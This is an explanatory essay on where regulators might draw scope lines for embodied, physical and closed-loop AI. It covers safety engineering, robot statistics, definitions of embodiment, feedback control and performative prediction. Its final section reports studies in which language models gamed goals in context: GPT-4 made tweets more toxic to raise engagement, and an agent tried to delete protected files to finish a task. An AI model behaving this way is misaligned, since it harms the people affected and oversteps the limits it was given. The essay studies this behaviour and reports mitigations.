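# Which AI systems count as embodied and closed-loop, and where rules for physical AI should apply

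## Sensors, decisions and actuators: the background

AI could help a nurse move a patient from a bed to a wheelchair in two ways. A chatbot can explain where to stand, how to place the sling and when to call a second person. A robot can put its arms under the patient and lift. Mistakes by either one can hurt someone, but the chatbot's mistake does no harm until the nurse acts on it, and the nurse may notice it first. The robot acts on its own mistakes, so it can hurt the patient before the nurse has a chance to intervene.

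The robot is an example of physical AI, which senses physical conditions, acts on them through actuators and uses the results to guide its next action. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, brake or pump. The chatbot is an informational system, meaning its outputs are text, images, scores or other data, with no direct path to an actuator. The questions are where to draw the line between the two and whether rules written for machines like the robot should also cover systems like the chatbot. Most of the difficulty comes from less clear cases, such as a program that recommends a drug dose to a nurse, or the same program connected to the pump that delivers the drug.

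### From sensor to physical effect

The robot acts on what its sensors measure. Cameras record where the patient is lying, and force sensors in the arms measure how much weight they bear. The sensors send these measurements as numbers to a model that developers trained on data. The model computes an estimate of the situation (the shoulders are here, the knees there) and a decision (slide one arm under the knees, then raise both arms slowly). A controller converts the decision into the amount of current each motor in each joint needs, and updates that amount many times a second. The motors, which are the actuators, turn current into force. The force acts on the physical process, here the patient's body, which rises, shifts its weight and may flinch. The sensors measure the change, and the model uses the new measurements to compute the next decision.

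Engineers divide the chain in different ways. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at the congress of the vehicle engineers' association SAE, lists four functions. Perception interprets the sensor data, planning works out possible actions, control carries out the movement, and monitoring detects faults or failing performance. In the account above, the model does both perception and planning, while monitoring runs alongside the chain and can interrupt it. The panel also observed that the industry is moving toward end-to-end designs, in which a single network handles both perception and planning. These designs compute more efficiently but are harder to interpret, because engineers can no longer inspect what passes from one stage to the next. The designs therefore need more testing after development.

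The chatbot's chain is much shorter, running only from a typed question to a text reply. The nurse performs any lift that follows, using their own eyes, judgment and muscles.

### A model, a system and a deployment

People often use "the AI" to mean any of three things, and rules that don't distinguish between them soon run into problems. A model is a set of learned numbers and the calculation that uses them. It can't move anything by itself, and the same model could in principle be used in both the chatbot and the robot. A system is the model plus everything else it needs to do a job. For the robot, that includes the cameras, controller, motors and battery, the software limits on speed and force, and the red button on its back.

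A good model can fail inside a badly matched system. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained on simulated high-definition images and fails with a real camera of much lower resolution, although neither the model nor the camera is faulty. For this reason the panel wanted people to judge embodied AI (their term for AI that acts through a physical device) as a complete system. They argued that test scores for the model alone are weak evidence that a product is ready.

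A deployment is a system at work in a particular place, under a particular organization, with its staff, procedures and permissions. For robotaxis, this includes remote assistance, limits on where the cars may drive and a duty to report collisions, none of which could be found by inspecting a car. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) examines the figures that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported to the California Public Utilities Commission for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times that quarter, about four times for every hundred rides. The company let its cars back on freeways at the end of July after keeping them off for more than two months, and in mid-August the commission approved a larger service area that included Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo reported 201 collisions for the quarter,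 a count that includes any contact, however minor.

### Safety engineering in an ordinary elevator

Safety engineering is the practice of finding hazards, limiting them by design and showing with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is much older than AI, and its basic terms are easiest to learn from a machine that most people ride without thinking about it.

A hazard is a possible source of harm. In an elevator, the open shaft behind a landing door and the heavy car hanging over a long drop are both hazards, even if no one ever gets hurt. Engineers use "risk" to mean how likely the harm is combined with how bad it would be.

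An elevator's operating domain is the set of stated conditions for which it was designed and approved: a maximum load, a certain power supply, regular maintenance, and no fire in the building. Outside those conditions, the elevator may still run well, but the evidence that it is safe no longer applies.

A safety function is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. In an elevator, the interlock on each landing door is a safety function because it keeps the car from setting off while the door is open. Another is the overspeed governor, which triggers clamps that grip the guide rails if the car descends too fast. Neither moves passengers between floors. Both work separately from the software that picks the next floor, so a poor choice by that software can delay passengers but cannot make the car leave with its door open.

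A safe state is a condition a system can fall back to in which it does no harm. For an elevator, this is usually a stationary car with the brake on. Designers make this the default by using springs to press the brake shut and an electromagnet to hold it open only while power flows, so a power cut stops the car. But a stopped car is dangerous in a burning building, so many elevators respond to a fire alarm by traveling to a set floor and opening their doors.

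The operating domain and safe state are harder to define for the hospital robot. Its operating domain has to include people, including a confused patient who grabs its arm halfway through a lift. Freezing in place would leave a frail person suspended, and cutting power to the motors might drop them. The safe state is probably one where the patient is back in bed, and the robot needs working motors to lower them there slowly.

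Li and colleagues report that the safety engineers on their panel wanted to keep established methods such as hazard analysis and extend them to systems whose behavior depends on training data, is partly probabilistic and can drift over time. The panel noted that nobody can list every scenario in advance in open settings. This is practitioners' judgment rather than a measured result, but the elevator example supports it. An inspector can list nearly everything an elevator will encounter in its shaft, but nobody can do that for a system operating in a ward or on a street.

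Small error rates also add up quickly in a machine that moves constantly. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. The figures are illustrative, and how many of those mistakes would hurt anyone depends largely on the robot's safety functions. For example, a hard limit on gripping force may keep a mistaken grip from breaking someone's wrist.

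### How many machines there are

Robots are common, but robots that run on modern AI are still fairly rare. The International Federation of Robotics reports in its release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation also counted shipments of almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, which work outside manufacturing in jobs such as moving goods.

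However, the 5 million figure gives little information about AI. The federation uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A machine can meet this definition without a learned model. Rachman and colleagues describe most robots now in use as single-purpose units that repeat one task, such as painting cars, and call the more versatile AI robots still "glitchy".

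Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimates that about 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026 alone, up 272% on a year earlier (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Forecasts for the whole of 2026 differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 60,000, while Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000. If the half-year estimate is right, reaching even the lower figure would require shipping more than twice as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first.

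How these humanoids are used is less clear. Industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode. But Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the share for entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data at more than 60%. The two sources may classify the same robots differently, since a humanoid hired to dance at a trade fair could count as commercial or as entertainment. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because a robot on a stage keeps its distance from people, which a robot on a hospital ward cannot do.

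Robotaxis are the clearest case of physical AI in everyday public use. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In June, it was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). The same article lists three Chinese companies among the top five in the business. One Chinese operator, Pony.ai, had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June (AutoTechInsight, 2026).

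General-purpose models, the kind that people know from chatbots, can now run robots, an ability that Rachman and colleagues call "astonishing". This newer development matters more for drawing boundaries than any of the totals above. One model could now plausibly both answer the nurse's question and steer the robot. The hardware lags behind. Mechanical hands remain far less dexterous than human ones, and a strong wind can knock an advanced humanoid off balance. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind whom Rachman and colleagues quote, expects robots in daily life in five to ten years.

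### Scope clauses and the two ways they fail

A governance framework is a set of rules that determines who must test a system, document it, monitor it in use and answer for it when something goes wrong. It can be a statute, a technical standard, the terms of a permit or a hospital's own purchasing policy. Someone must be responsible for each duty, and for the lifting robot that could be the company that trained the model, the manufacturer that built the machine around it, or the hospital that put it on the ward. Li and colleagues write that many existing frameworks predate physical systems that learn, and that companies may not know what they must report, what evidence regulators will accept, how liability is divided or which duties continue after deployment.

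A framework's scope clause states which systems and organizations the rest of the framework applies to. Suppose a rule requires an annual test of the emergency stop under full load. Without a scope clause, the rule would apply even to chatbot makers, who have no emergency stop to test. In practice, every organization would probably assume that the rule applied only to others.

A clause can apply to the model, the system or the deployment, and each choice has a drawback. If it applies to the model, using a general-purpose model in one robot brings every chatbot built on that model under the robot rules. Applying it to the system separates the chatbot from the robot, but may not cover a hospital that uses a properly working robot on patients heavier than its limit. Applying it to the deployment would cover that hospital, but the hospital would also have to vouch for motors and software that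 only the manufacturer understands.

Rules for robots can be drawn too broadly. If they also covered a hospital's chatbot, its maker would have to write a hazard analysis for moving parts even though the chatbot has none. The hospital might give up a useful tool to avoid the paperwork, and inspectors would spend time reviewing it instead of inspecting robots.

A rule for physical AI can also cover too little. A clause limited to robots would leave out the dosing program wired to the pump, since nothing in it walks or lifts, yet a wrong number from the program sends the wrong dose straight into a vein. A clause limited to machinery might cover the pump but not the software that sets the dose, particularly if a different company supplies that software over a network. Simply widening the clause would bring in the program, but it would bring in chatbots too. To avoid both errors, the drafters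 need a criterion based on what makes the wired program dangerous.

It is not obvious that the robot rules should exclude the chatbot. Li and colleagues write that a poor recommendation from software "may be inconvenient", while a similar decision in the physical world can create a safety risk. In the nurse's case, this understates the risk from software, because bad advice on lifting can injure the patient and the nurse. The nurse's chance to notice the mistake protects them both. Whether the rules should leave out the chatbot depends on how often nurses notice bad advice, and on whether other rules, such as those on medical information or professional duty, already cover that advice.

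## What counts as embodied

The most obvious criterion for a scope clause is a body, and an inspector can usually see that the lifting robot has one and the chatbot does not. But researchers have disagreed about embodiment since at least the early 1990s, and some of their definitions cover a program that browses web pages, or even a rock. Many authors who want new rules for robots start from a physical body. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), for instance, uses "embodied AI" for intelligent systems with physical bodies that can perceive, decide and act in the real world. Li and colleagues gave non-specialists a shorter version, "AI that can do something physical".

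Six cases help to show where the definitions differ:

- A simulated household robot is a program that fetches cups in a computer-generated kitchen.
- A teleoperated arm copies the hand movements of a person at a console.
- Adaptive traffic signals estimate how busy the roads are, change the length of the green lights and check how the traffic responds.
- The controller of the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion machine, adjusts magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in shape.
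- A camera on a hospital ward watches for falls and records them, but triggers nothing.
- A talking robot sits on a bedside table with microphones and a speaker but no motors.

### Bodies that shape behavior

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks called a robot embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses. He distinguished this from being situated, which means responding to the here and now instead of to an abstract description of the world. His *New Approaches to Robotics*, from the same year, gives an example of each property without the other. An airline reservation system is situated because its answers change as its database changes, but it is not embodied because it only sends and receives messages. A spray-painting robot of the time was embodied because it had to correct its movements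 for gravity, but it was not situated because it could not perceive the shape of the object in front of it and only followed a programmed series of motions. Presumably it would not have perceived a person in its way either, so a machine with a body can be dangerous even if it has very little intelligence.

Brooks had two reasons for insisting that AI systems have bodies. First, he argued that the symbols inside a program get their meaning only through contact with the world. Second, researchers can always claim that their simulated sensors are realistic, but they have to build a physical robot to find out whether that is true. The second reason also applies to regulation, because it gives an inspector grounds for refusing to accept simulated tests as the only proof that a robot is safe.

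In *Interacting with the real world*, Pfeifer and Gomez argued that behavior comes from the body's shape, its materials, its control system and its surroundings together. This goes beyond the claim that intelligence requires a body. One example is the passive dynamic walker, which walks with no motor or controller, but only down slopes of certain angles. Wide feet guide its sideways motion, soft heels steady each landing, and swinging arms keep it from twisting. Another robot, Stumpy, can walk, turn on the spot and move sideways with just two powered joints, because its springy feet and weighted upper beam produce much of the movement. Fitting the passive walker with hard heels would change its gait, even though it has no software. Similarly, an evaluator who examines only the code of a robot that has software can miss part of what determines its behavior.

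By these standards the teleoperated arm is embodied, since it has a body and must correct for gravity as the paint robot did, even though a person makes all its decisions. The simulated household robot is not embodied, and neither is the ward camera, which takes no actions. The traffic signals have no single body. The tokamak is harder to classify. It is not a robot, but the shape of its vessel and the position of its magnets limit what the controller can sense and do, much as legs limit a walker.

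### Definitions that need no body

*On Bots and Bacteria* (Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 1999) defines embodiment as a relation between a system and its environment. A system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can disturb X and some of X's possible states can disturb E. The definition does not require either X or E to be physical.

Quick and colleagues' own example was Phenomorph, a program modeled on the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium swims smoothly when it meets nutrients and tumbles in random directions when it doesn't. Phenomorph "swims" and "tumbles" by following hyperlinks between web pages, with keywords chosen by the user serving as nutrients. Quick and colleagues also wanted to measure degrees of embodiment, for example by how much information can pass between a system and its environment. By that measure, a robot with richer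 sensors is more embodied than one with a single switch.

The relational definition covers almost everything. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) illustrates the problem with a granite outcrop in Antarctica, which the wind wears down and which in turn alters the flow of the air. All six cases qualify as well, including the ward camera, which gives off a little heat. The definition is still useful because it requires people to name the environment. The simulated household robot is embodied only in its simulated kitchen, so a regulator could exclude it by limiting E to places where people live and work. The chatbot would remain covered, because its replies change the nurse's screen and the nurse's questions change its replies.

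In *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, Riegler (2002) complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment without including trivial cases. Ziemke responded to the confusion by listing six notions of embodiment from the literature. The broadest, which Ziemke called structural coupling, defines embodiment by a system's relation to its environment. Historical embodiment requires that a system's present form come from past interaction with its environment, so a simulated robot that learned its way around a simulated home could qualify. Physical embodiment requires a material body, which excludes software agents but includes granite, tables and chairs. Some authors narrow this to bodies with sensors and motors. Ziemke did not list that version separately because it is hard to say how sensors and motors differ from other channels of influence.

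The remaining notions come from the study of living things. "Organismoid" embodiment requires a body that resembles an organism's in some relevant way. A small wheeled robot met this standard because its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, which helped it respond to cricket song. "Organismic" embodiment requires a living body, so none of the six cases has it. Social embodiment concerns the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in interactions between people. A talking robot with a humanlike face would do fairly well on resemblance and social cues, while the tokamak would fail on both. These notions were meant to explain cognition and are poor guides to danger.

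In *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach*, Mossbridge (2024) dropped the requirement to act. Under this definition, an AI system is embodied if it has continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as its battery level, processor load and success rate. Mossbridge compared a system that senses without acting to a paralyzed human, and said simulated bodies may count too. The ward camera would qualify if its software tracks the camera's condition, as would a phone assistant that monitors the phone's battery. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) takes the more common position that the body must enable both sensing and motor control.

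*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines an agent as embodied when its sensors, its actuators and the policy that selects its actions are part of the environment, so that events there can alter them. Simulated agents that learn from rewards have this property to a small degree, and living organisms have it to an extreme degree. The definition measures how the environment can affect a machine rather than how the machine can affect people, which is what regulators mostly care about.

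### The Shanghai definition of physical AI

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, published one of the most detailed definitions in October. The team presented it as a framework for its own monograph and acknowledged that the field has not agreed on one. It runs clause by clause as follows:

- "The capacity of an artificial system": the ability belongs to the whole system, which may be spread over many devices. A perception model or a planner does not qualify by itself.
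- "To perceive physical environment states": the system measures things such as position, force, temperature or pressure.
- "Maintain task-relevant representations of physical relationships and action consequences": the system keeps some record of how things stand and what an action would do, for instance that a cup spills when tilted. This can be an explicit map or something implicit in a trained network.
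- "Select and execute interventions through physical interfaces": the system chooses an action and carries it out, with its own motors or by commanding other equipment.
- "Using feedback to achieve objectives": the system checks the result and corrects its behavior, for instance by tightening its grip when an object slips.
- "Under physical, operational, and computational constraints": the system works within limits such as energy, the strength of materials and the time available for computing.

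The team drew four implications. Observations must correspond to real conditions, which rules out the simulated household robot. The system must have some way to intervene, which rules out the ward camera. A system that perceives without acting, the team wrote, "merely observes its environment". Feedback, including any gap between the expected and actual outcome, must affect the system's later behavior. Finally, anyone who claims that a system is intelligent needs evidence that it infers, predicts, plans or adapts, because having sensors and actuators does not show that it does.

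The requirement for evidence makes the definition difficult to turn into law. The Shanghai team described a continuum from a fixed regulator, such as a simple thermostat, to a system that adapts across changing tasks, and declined to draw an absolute boundary. Leaving the boundary open is sensible for research, but in a law's scope clause it would let a manufacturer argue that its machine adapts too little to count, even though a machine that adapts poorly may be more dangerous than one that adapts well.

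The team also separated physical AI from three neighboring ideas. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a particular body. Researchers in the field often include simulated bodies, and the Habitat platform was built to train virtual agents in three-dimensional environments. Physical AI has to intervene in real processes, but it can do so through equipment spread across a city or a laboratory. Deployed robots count as both. The team's examples of physical AI without a conventional robot body are the traffic signals and the tokamak. Degrave and colleagues had used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to produce a controller for the tokamak's plasma. The team added that a traffic controller qualifies only if it closes the loop between what it observes, what it decides and what happens on the road.

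A cyber-physical system joins computation to a physical process, and its designers pay particular attention to timing and simultaneous events. It can run on fixed logic, as an ordinary elevator with a programmed controller does, so it need not include physical AI. A tokamak with a learned controller is both a cyber-physical system and an example of physical AI.

A digital twin is a digital model tied to a specific physical thing and updated with data from it. A factory might use a twin of its production line to estimate how the line would respond to a new schedule. The twin doesn't have to choose or carry out any action. If the factory let the twin's predictions set the line's speed automatically, the twin would become part of a physical AI system, even if its code stayed the same.

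Other papers draw these lines differently. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses "physical AI" in one sense as another name for embodied AI. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) limits embodied agents to those with physical bodies, such as industrial arms or unmanned vehicles, and excludes virtual ones. These differences can also affect statistics. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, in which 58% of organizations were already using physical AI to some extent. Robots with modern AI are still rare, so that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what respondents counted as physical AI.

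### The six cases compared

In the legal literature, Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, described robots as mechanical objects that sense the world, process what they sense and act on the world. A laptop with a camera falls short of this definition because it does not act, and a remote-controlled car with a camera falls short because a person does the processing. Calo treated all three abilities as matters of degree, and assumed that a system acts only if it changes its environment directly, so providing information alone does not count.

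Few of these authors discussed all six cases, so many of the entries below are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | A body that acts and senses (Brooks) | Mutual disturbance (Quick and colleagues) | Sensory access (Mossbridge) | Physical AI (Shanghai team) | Sense, process, act (Calo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household robot | No | Yes, in its simulation | Possibly | No | No |
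| Teleoperated arm | Yes | Yes | Only if it contains a model | No | Partly |
| Adaptive traffic signals | No | Yes | Yes, if they monitor themselves | Yes | Unclear |
| TCV tokamak controller | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it monitors itself | Yes | Yes |
| Ward camera | No | Yes | Yes, if it monitors itself | No | No |
| Talking robot | Barely | Yes | Yes, if it monitors itself | Probably not | Probably not |

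Infrastructure that has no single body fits best under the relational and Shanghai definitions. Agents that cannot hurt anyone count as embodied under the relational definition, Mossbridge's allowance for simulation, and the common research usage that includes virtual agents.

The teleoperated arm fails the Shanghai test because a person selects its movements, yet it can break a wrist as easily as an autonomous arm can. Some real products are also hard to classify as either teleoperated or autonomous. Calo noted that the Da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon controls, combines what it senses with the surgeon's input to improve precision. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) places direct teleoperation, in which a person controls every movement in real time, at level 0 of a six-level scale of embodied autonomy. The human role shrinks at each higher level.

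The traffic signals and the talking robot are more alike than their entries suggest, because both affect the physical world through people's responses. A traffic light displays information, and drivers do the braking. The Shanghai team can still count a signal change as an intervention because it changes the flow of traffic. But a talking robot that tells a frail patient to stand up also changes what happens on the ward. The main difference is that drivers nearly always obey a red light and the law requires them to, which is a fact about people and has little to do with hardware.

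Calo saw a similar problem with a projected human image that converses with visitors, has a line of credit and can order takeout food. Calo thought it would take a "somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that such a system acts on the world.

### Should a rule depend on a body?

The first argument for a body criterion concerns failure. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that physical systems need distinct governance because their failures affect the world immediately and can take forms that nobody predicted. Monitoring the system as it runs and containing the damage is therefore more useful than reviewing a failure afterwards. A body also determines which precautions are possible. Limits on force and speed make sense for the lifting robot, as does testing on the actual hardware, for the reasons Brooks and Pfeifer gave.

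Embodiment also matters legally, because software that can physically injure people does not fit easily into US legal arrangements made for software that could only cause financial loss or spread insults. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) describes how judges limited liability for purely economic losses from digital technology, and how Congress gave online services immunity for much of what passed through them. Robotics, Calo wrote in an abstract reprinted in Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014), combines "the promiscuity of data with the capacity to do physical harm".

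Balkin nonetheless rejected the body as the essential feature. Computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can injure someone. In Balkin's view, a robot matters legally because its programming and its interaction with its surroundings cause the harm. Software that trades securities also has these features, and an unstable market can be catastrophic without anyone being touched. Balkin also pointed to homes in which one program controls the heating, locks the gates and orders the groceries, so it has both physical and economic effects. Balkin argued that how to define a technology depends on what the definition is for.

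This last point seems right, and it weakens some calls for rules specific to embodied AI. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argued that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient, and recommended mandatory testing and certification along with clearer liability. But the risks they listed include mass surveillance and economic disruption as well as physical injury. A fixed camera can conduct surveillance without moving anything, and office software can displace workers. If the rules are meant to prevent those harms, limiting them to AI systems with bodies leaves out many of the systems that cause them.

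Others would drop the criterion. *The Authority Resolution Framework*, a scheme for deciding who or what may make which decisions, applies to both software and hardware. It notes that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has extended its AI guidance to agents that control devices, and recommends giving them as few permissions as possible and requiring human approval. Both measures would also suit an agent that makes payments. Etzioni made a similar argument earlier about research in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. He proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, and held that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for studying intelligence. But his claim was about where to do experiments, and it doesn't show that a damaged database and a crushed hand call for the same precautions.

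Having a body therefore works better as a trigger for particular duties, such as force limits and hardware tests, than as a condition for being covered by a framework at all. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* acknowledges that even disembodied agents can affect the physical world through intermediaries. The dosing program wired to a pump is one example. The Shanghai definition would cover that program if it measured the patient's response and adjusted the dose, but perhaps not if it applied a fixed formula, even though the danger to the patient would be much the same.

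## What counts as a closed loop

A dosing program that measures the patient's response and adjusts the next dose works in a closed loop. A program that applies a fixed formula works in an open loop, because the patient's response doesn't affect later doses. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more changing systems influence each other. The loop is closed when the systems connect in a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. The definition doesn't require machinery, and the page's examples include ecosystems and the Internet as well as thermostats and cruise control.

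### An error that feedback holds down

Suppose a delivery robot should follow a line down the middle of a hospital corridor, and a worn wheel pushes it 1 cm to the left every second. Let x(k) be its distance from the line, in centimeters, after k seconds. If the robot measures x each second and steers back by a share K of it, then

x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k) + 1

With K = 0 the robot makes no correction and the loop is open. The error grows by 1 cm every second, so after a minute the robot is 60 cm off the line and probably scraping the wall. With K = 0.8 the error goes from 1 cm to 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, and settles at 1.25 cm. It stops there because the correction, 0.8 × 1.25, is exactly 1 cm and cancels the push from the wheel.

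A designer who knew about the wheel could also tell the robot to steer 1 cm to the right every second without measuring anything. This open-loop fix works until the wheel wears further. If the push rises to 1.1 cm per second, the open-loop robot's error grows by 0.1 cm every second without limit, while the closed-loop robot's error rises from 1.25 cm to 1.375 cm and stays there. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) similarly argue that correcting an industrial process with adjustments worked out in advance requires exact knowledge of the process, which engineers usually lack.

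Feedback has its own problems. The robot never gets back to the line, because a correction proportional to the error vanishes when the error does. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, controllers of this kind with gains (the equivalent of K) of 1, 2 and 5 missed their target by 50%, 33% and 17%, and a gain of 8 made the system unstable. Adding a term that accumulates past errors removes the remaining error if the system settles at all, since the total keeps changing until the error is zero. The corridor robot also becomes unstable if it corrects too hard. With K = 2.5, its error runs 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, 3.44, in widening swings from side to side. A delay between measuring and steering can cause the same instability at a lower K. An inspector therefore can't assume that a machine is safe just because it uses feedback.

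### Operation, retraining and testing

The corridor robot's loop runs while the robot works, but people also use "closed loop" for feedback between versions of a model. Suppose a company retrains its hiring model each year on how well its new employees performed. The training data doesn't show how the applicants the model turned down would have performed, so the model's past decisions shape its future ones.

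Retraining doesn't always create a closed loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies a system as an open loop with memory if the new data don't depend on the model's decisions. A weather model retrained on each day's weather is an example, because its forecasts don't affect the weather.

*Physical AI* describes three nested loops. The fastest adjusts position, speed or force in real time, the middle one revises the plan as the task proceeds, and the slowest learns from deployment data. A robot whose maker freezes the model before sale has only the two faster loops.

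In research on self-driving cars, "closed loop" often describes a type of test. In an open-loop test, evaluators feed recorded sensor data to the driving software and compare the path it plans with the path the human driver took. The plan never moves a car, so a small steering error can't put the car in a worse position a second later. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and generates what the car would see next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that closed-loop tests score the software in situations that result from its own driving, instead of situations that an expert driver got into, as in open-loop tests.

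Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between closeness to the human path and closed-loop performance. The system that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. They also cite an earlier finding that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on one dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

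Newer open-loop scores, which check for collisions and progress along the route, matched closed-loop scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though the comparison covered only eight systems. SafeDrive, a very cautious system, still fell from third place in the open-loop ranking to fifth in the closed-loop ranking because the closed-loop test penalized slow driving.

A simulator can also close only part of the loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) updates the tested car's view as the car moves but replays the other road users from a recording, so they can't brake for it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AETHER* that replaying recorded traffic inflates the number of collisions but undercounts those the tested car causes. A regulator who receives "closed-loop" test results therefore needs to ask which parts of the simulation could react to the car.

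### Predictions that change what they predict

A loop can run entirely through people's decisions, without an actuator. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher rate makes default more likely, so the model helps cause the outcome it predicts.

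Standard machine learning looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people make decisions with a model whose parameters are θ. They defined a model's performative risk as its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

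Here Z is one case, such as a borrower's features and whether they repaid. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model was about that case. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

One of these two properties can hold without the other, as Perdomo and colleagues showed with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time before anyone uses a model, and the real chance then rises 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%. A model trained on the early data predicts 70%. Once people use that prediction, the real chance rises to 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the real chance to 74.8%, and further retraining brings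 both toward 75%.

The predictions follow the same pattern as the corridor robot's errors. They exceed 50% by 20, 24 and 24.8 points, which is 20 times the robot's errors of 1, 1.2 and 1.24. The retrained model is stable and accurate at 75%, but it is not optimal. A model that predicted 83% would have a lower expected loss, even though the coin would then land heads only about 77% of the time, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the same were true of borrowers, a bank could lower its model's expected loss by making people's prospects more extreme.

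Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. When people react too strongly to the model, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so each retraining flips the prediction. A traffic app could behave this way if its forecast of a jam sent every driver to another road.

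Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, over a certain range of ε, methods for finding a stable model produce one with the highest possible performative risk. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes later methods that slow retraining to avoid large jumps between versions. This work is mostly theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data in their simulations but modeled the applicants' reactions, so the results don't show how strong the effect is in actual lending.

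### Recommenders and language models

A news recommender can be part of several loops at once. Pagan and colleagues note that the time a reader spends on an article depends on what the system showed them, and that the system then uses this time to make later recommendations. This loop exists even if the reader's interests never change. If the articles change the reader's opinions, and those opinions affect how the reader responds to later articles, there is a second loop. The company adds a third if it retrains the model on the resulting data.

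The effects can be hard to see from inside the company. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Those speakers may stop using the product, leaving the company with recordings from native speakers only, and the next version may serve non-native speakers even worse. But Pagan and colleagues also found that feedback can reduce bias.

Language models can enter a loop without any retraining, because their outputs change what they read next. Pan and colleagues (2024) used the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where a model, over repeated rounds, gets better at its assigned goal but also does more harm. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the original results. GPT-4 made its tweets more toxic as it tried to increase engagement, and an agent running on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish a task.

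Wan and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on four models. In the tweet task, each model revised its tweets over several rounds while an automated tool scored their toxicity. Toxicity rose in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 3.1. Random variation would produce a rise in roughly half the runs, so the GPT-3.5 share is weak evidence by itself, although that model's average upward trend was statistically significant. In the other task, agents used simulated software tools to carry out instructions. GPT-4 judged their behavior and detected unsafe behavior at rates between 22% and 33%.

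Wan and colleagues then had each model list safety constraints before acting and select from several candidate outputs. For GPT-4, these measures reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37%. The benefit in the tool task is less certain, because the paper gives GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe behavior with these measures as 6.99% in one table and 2.08% in another.

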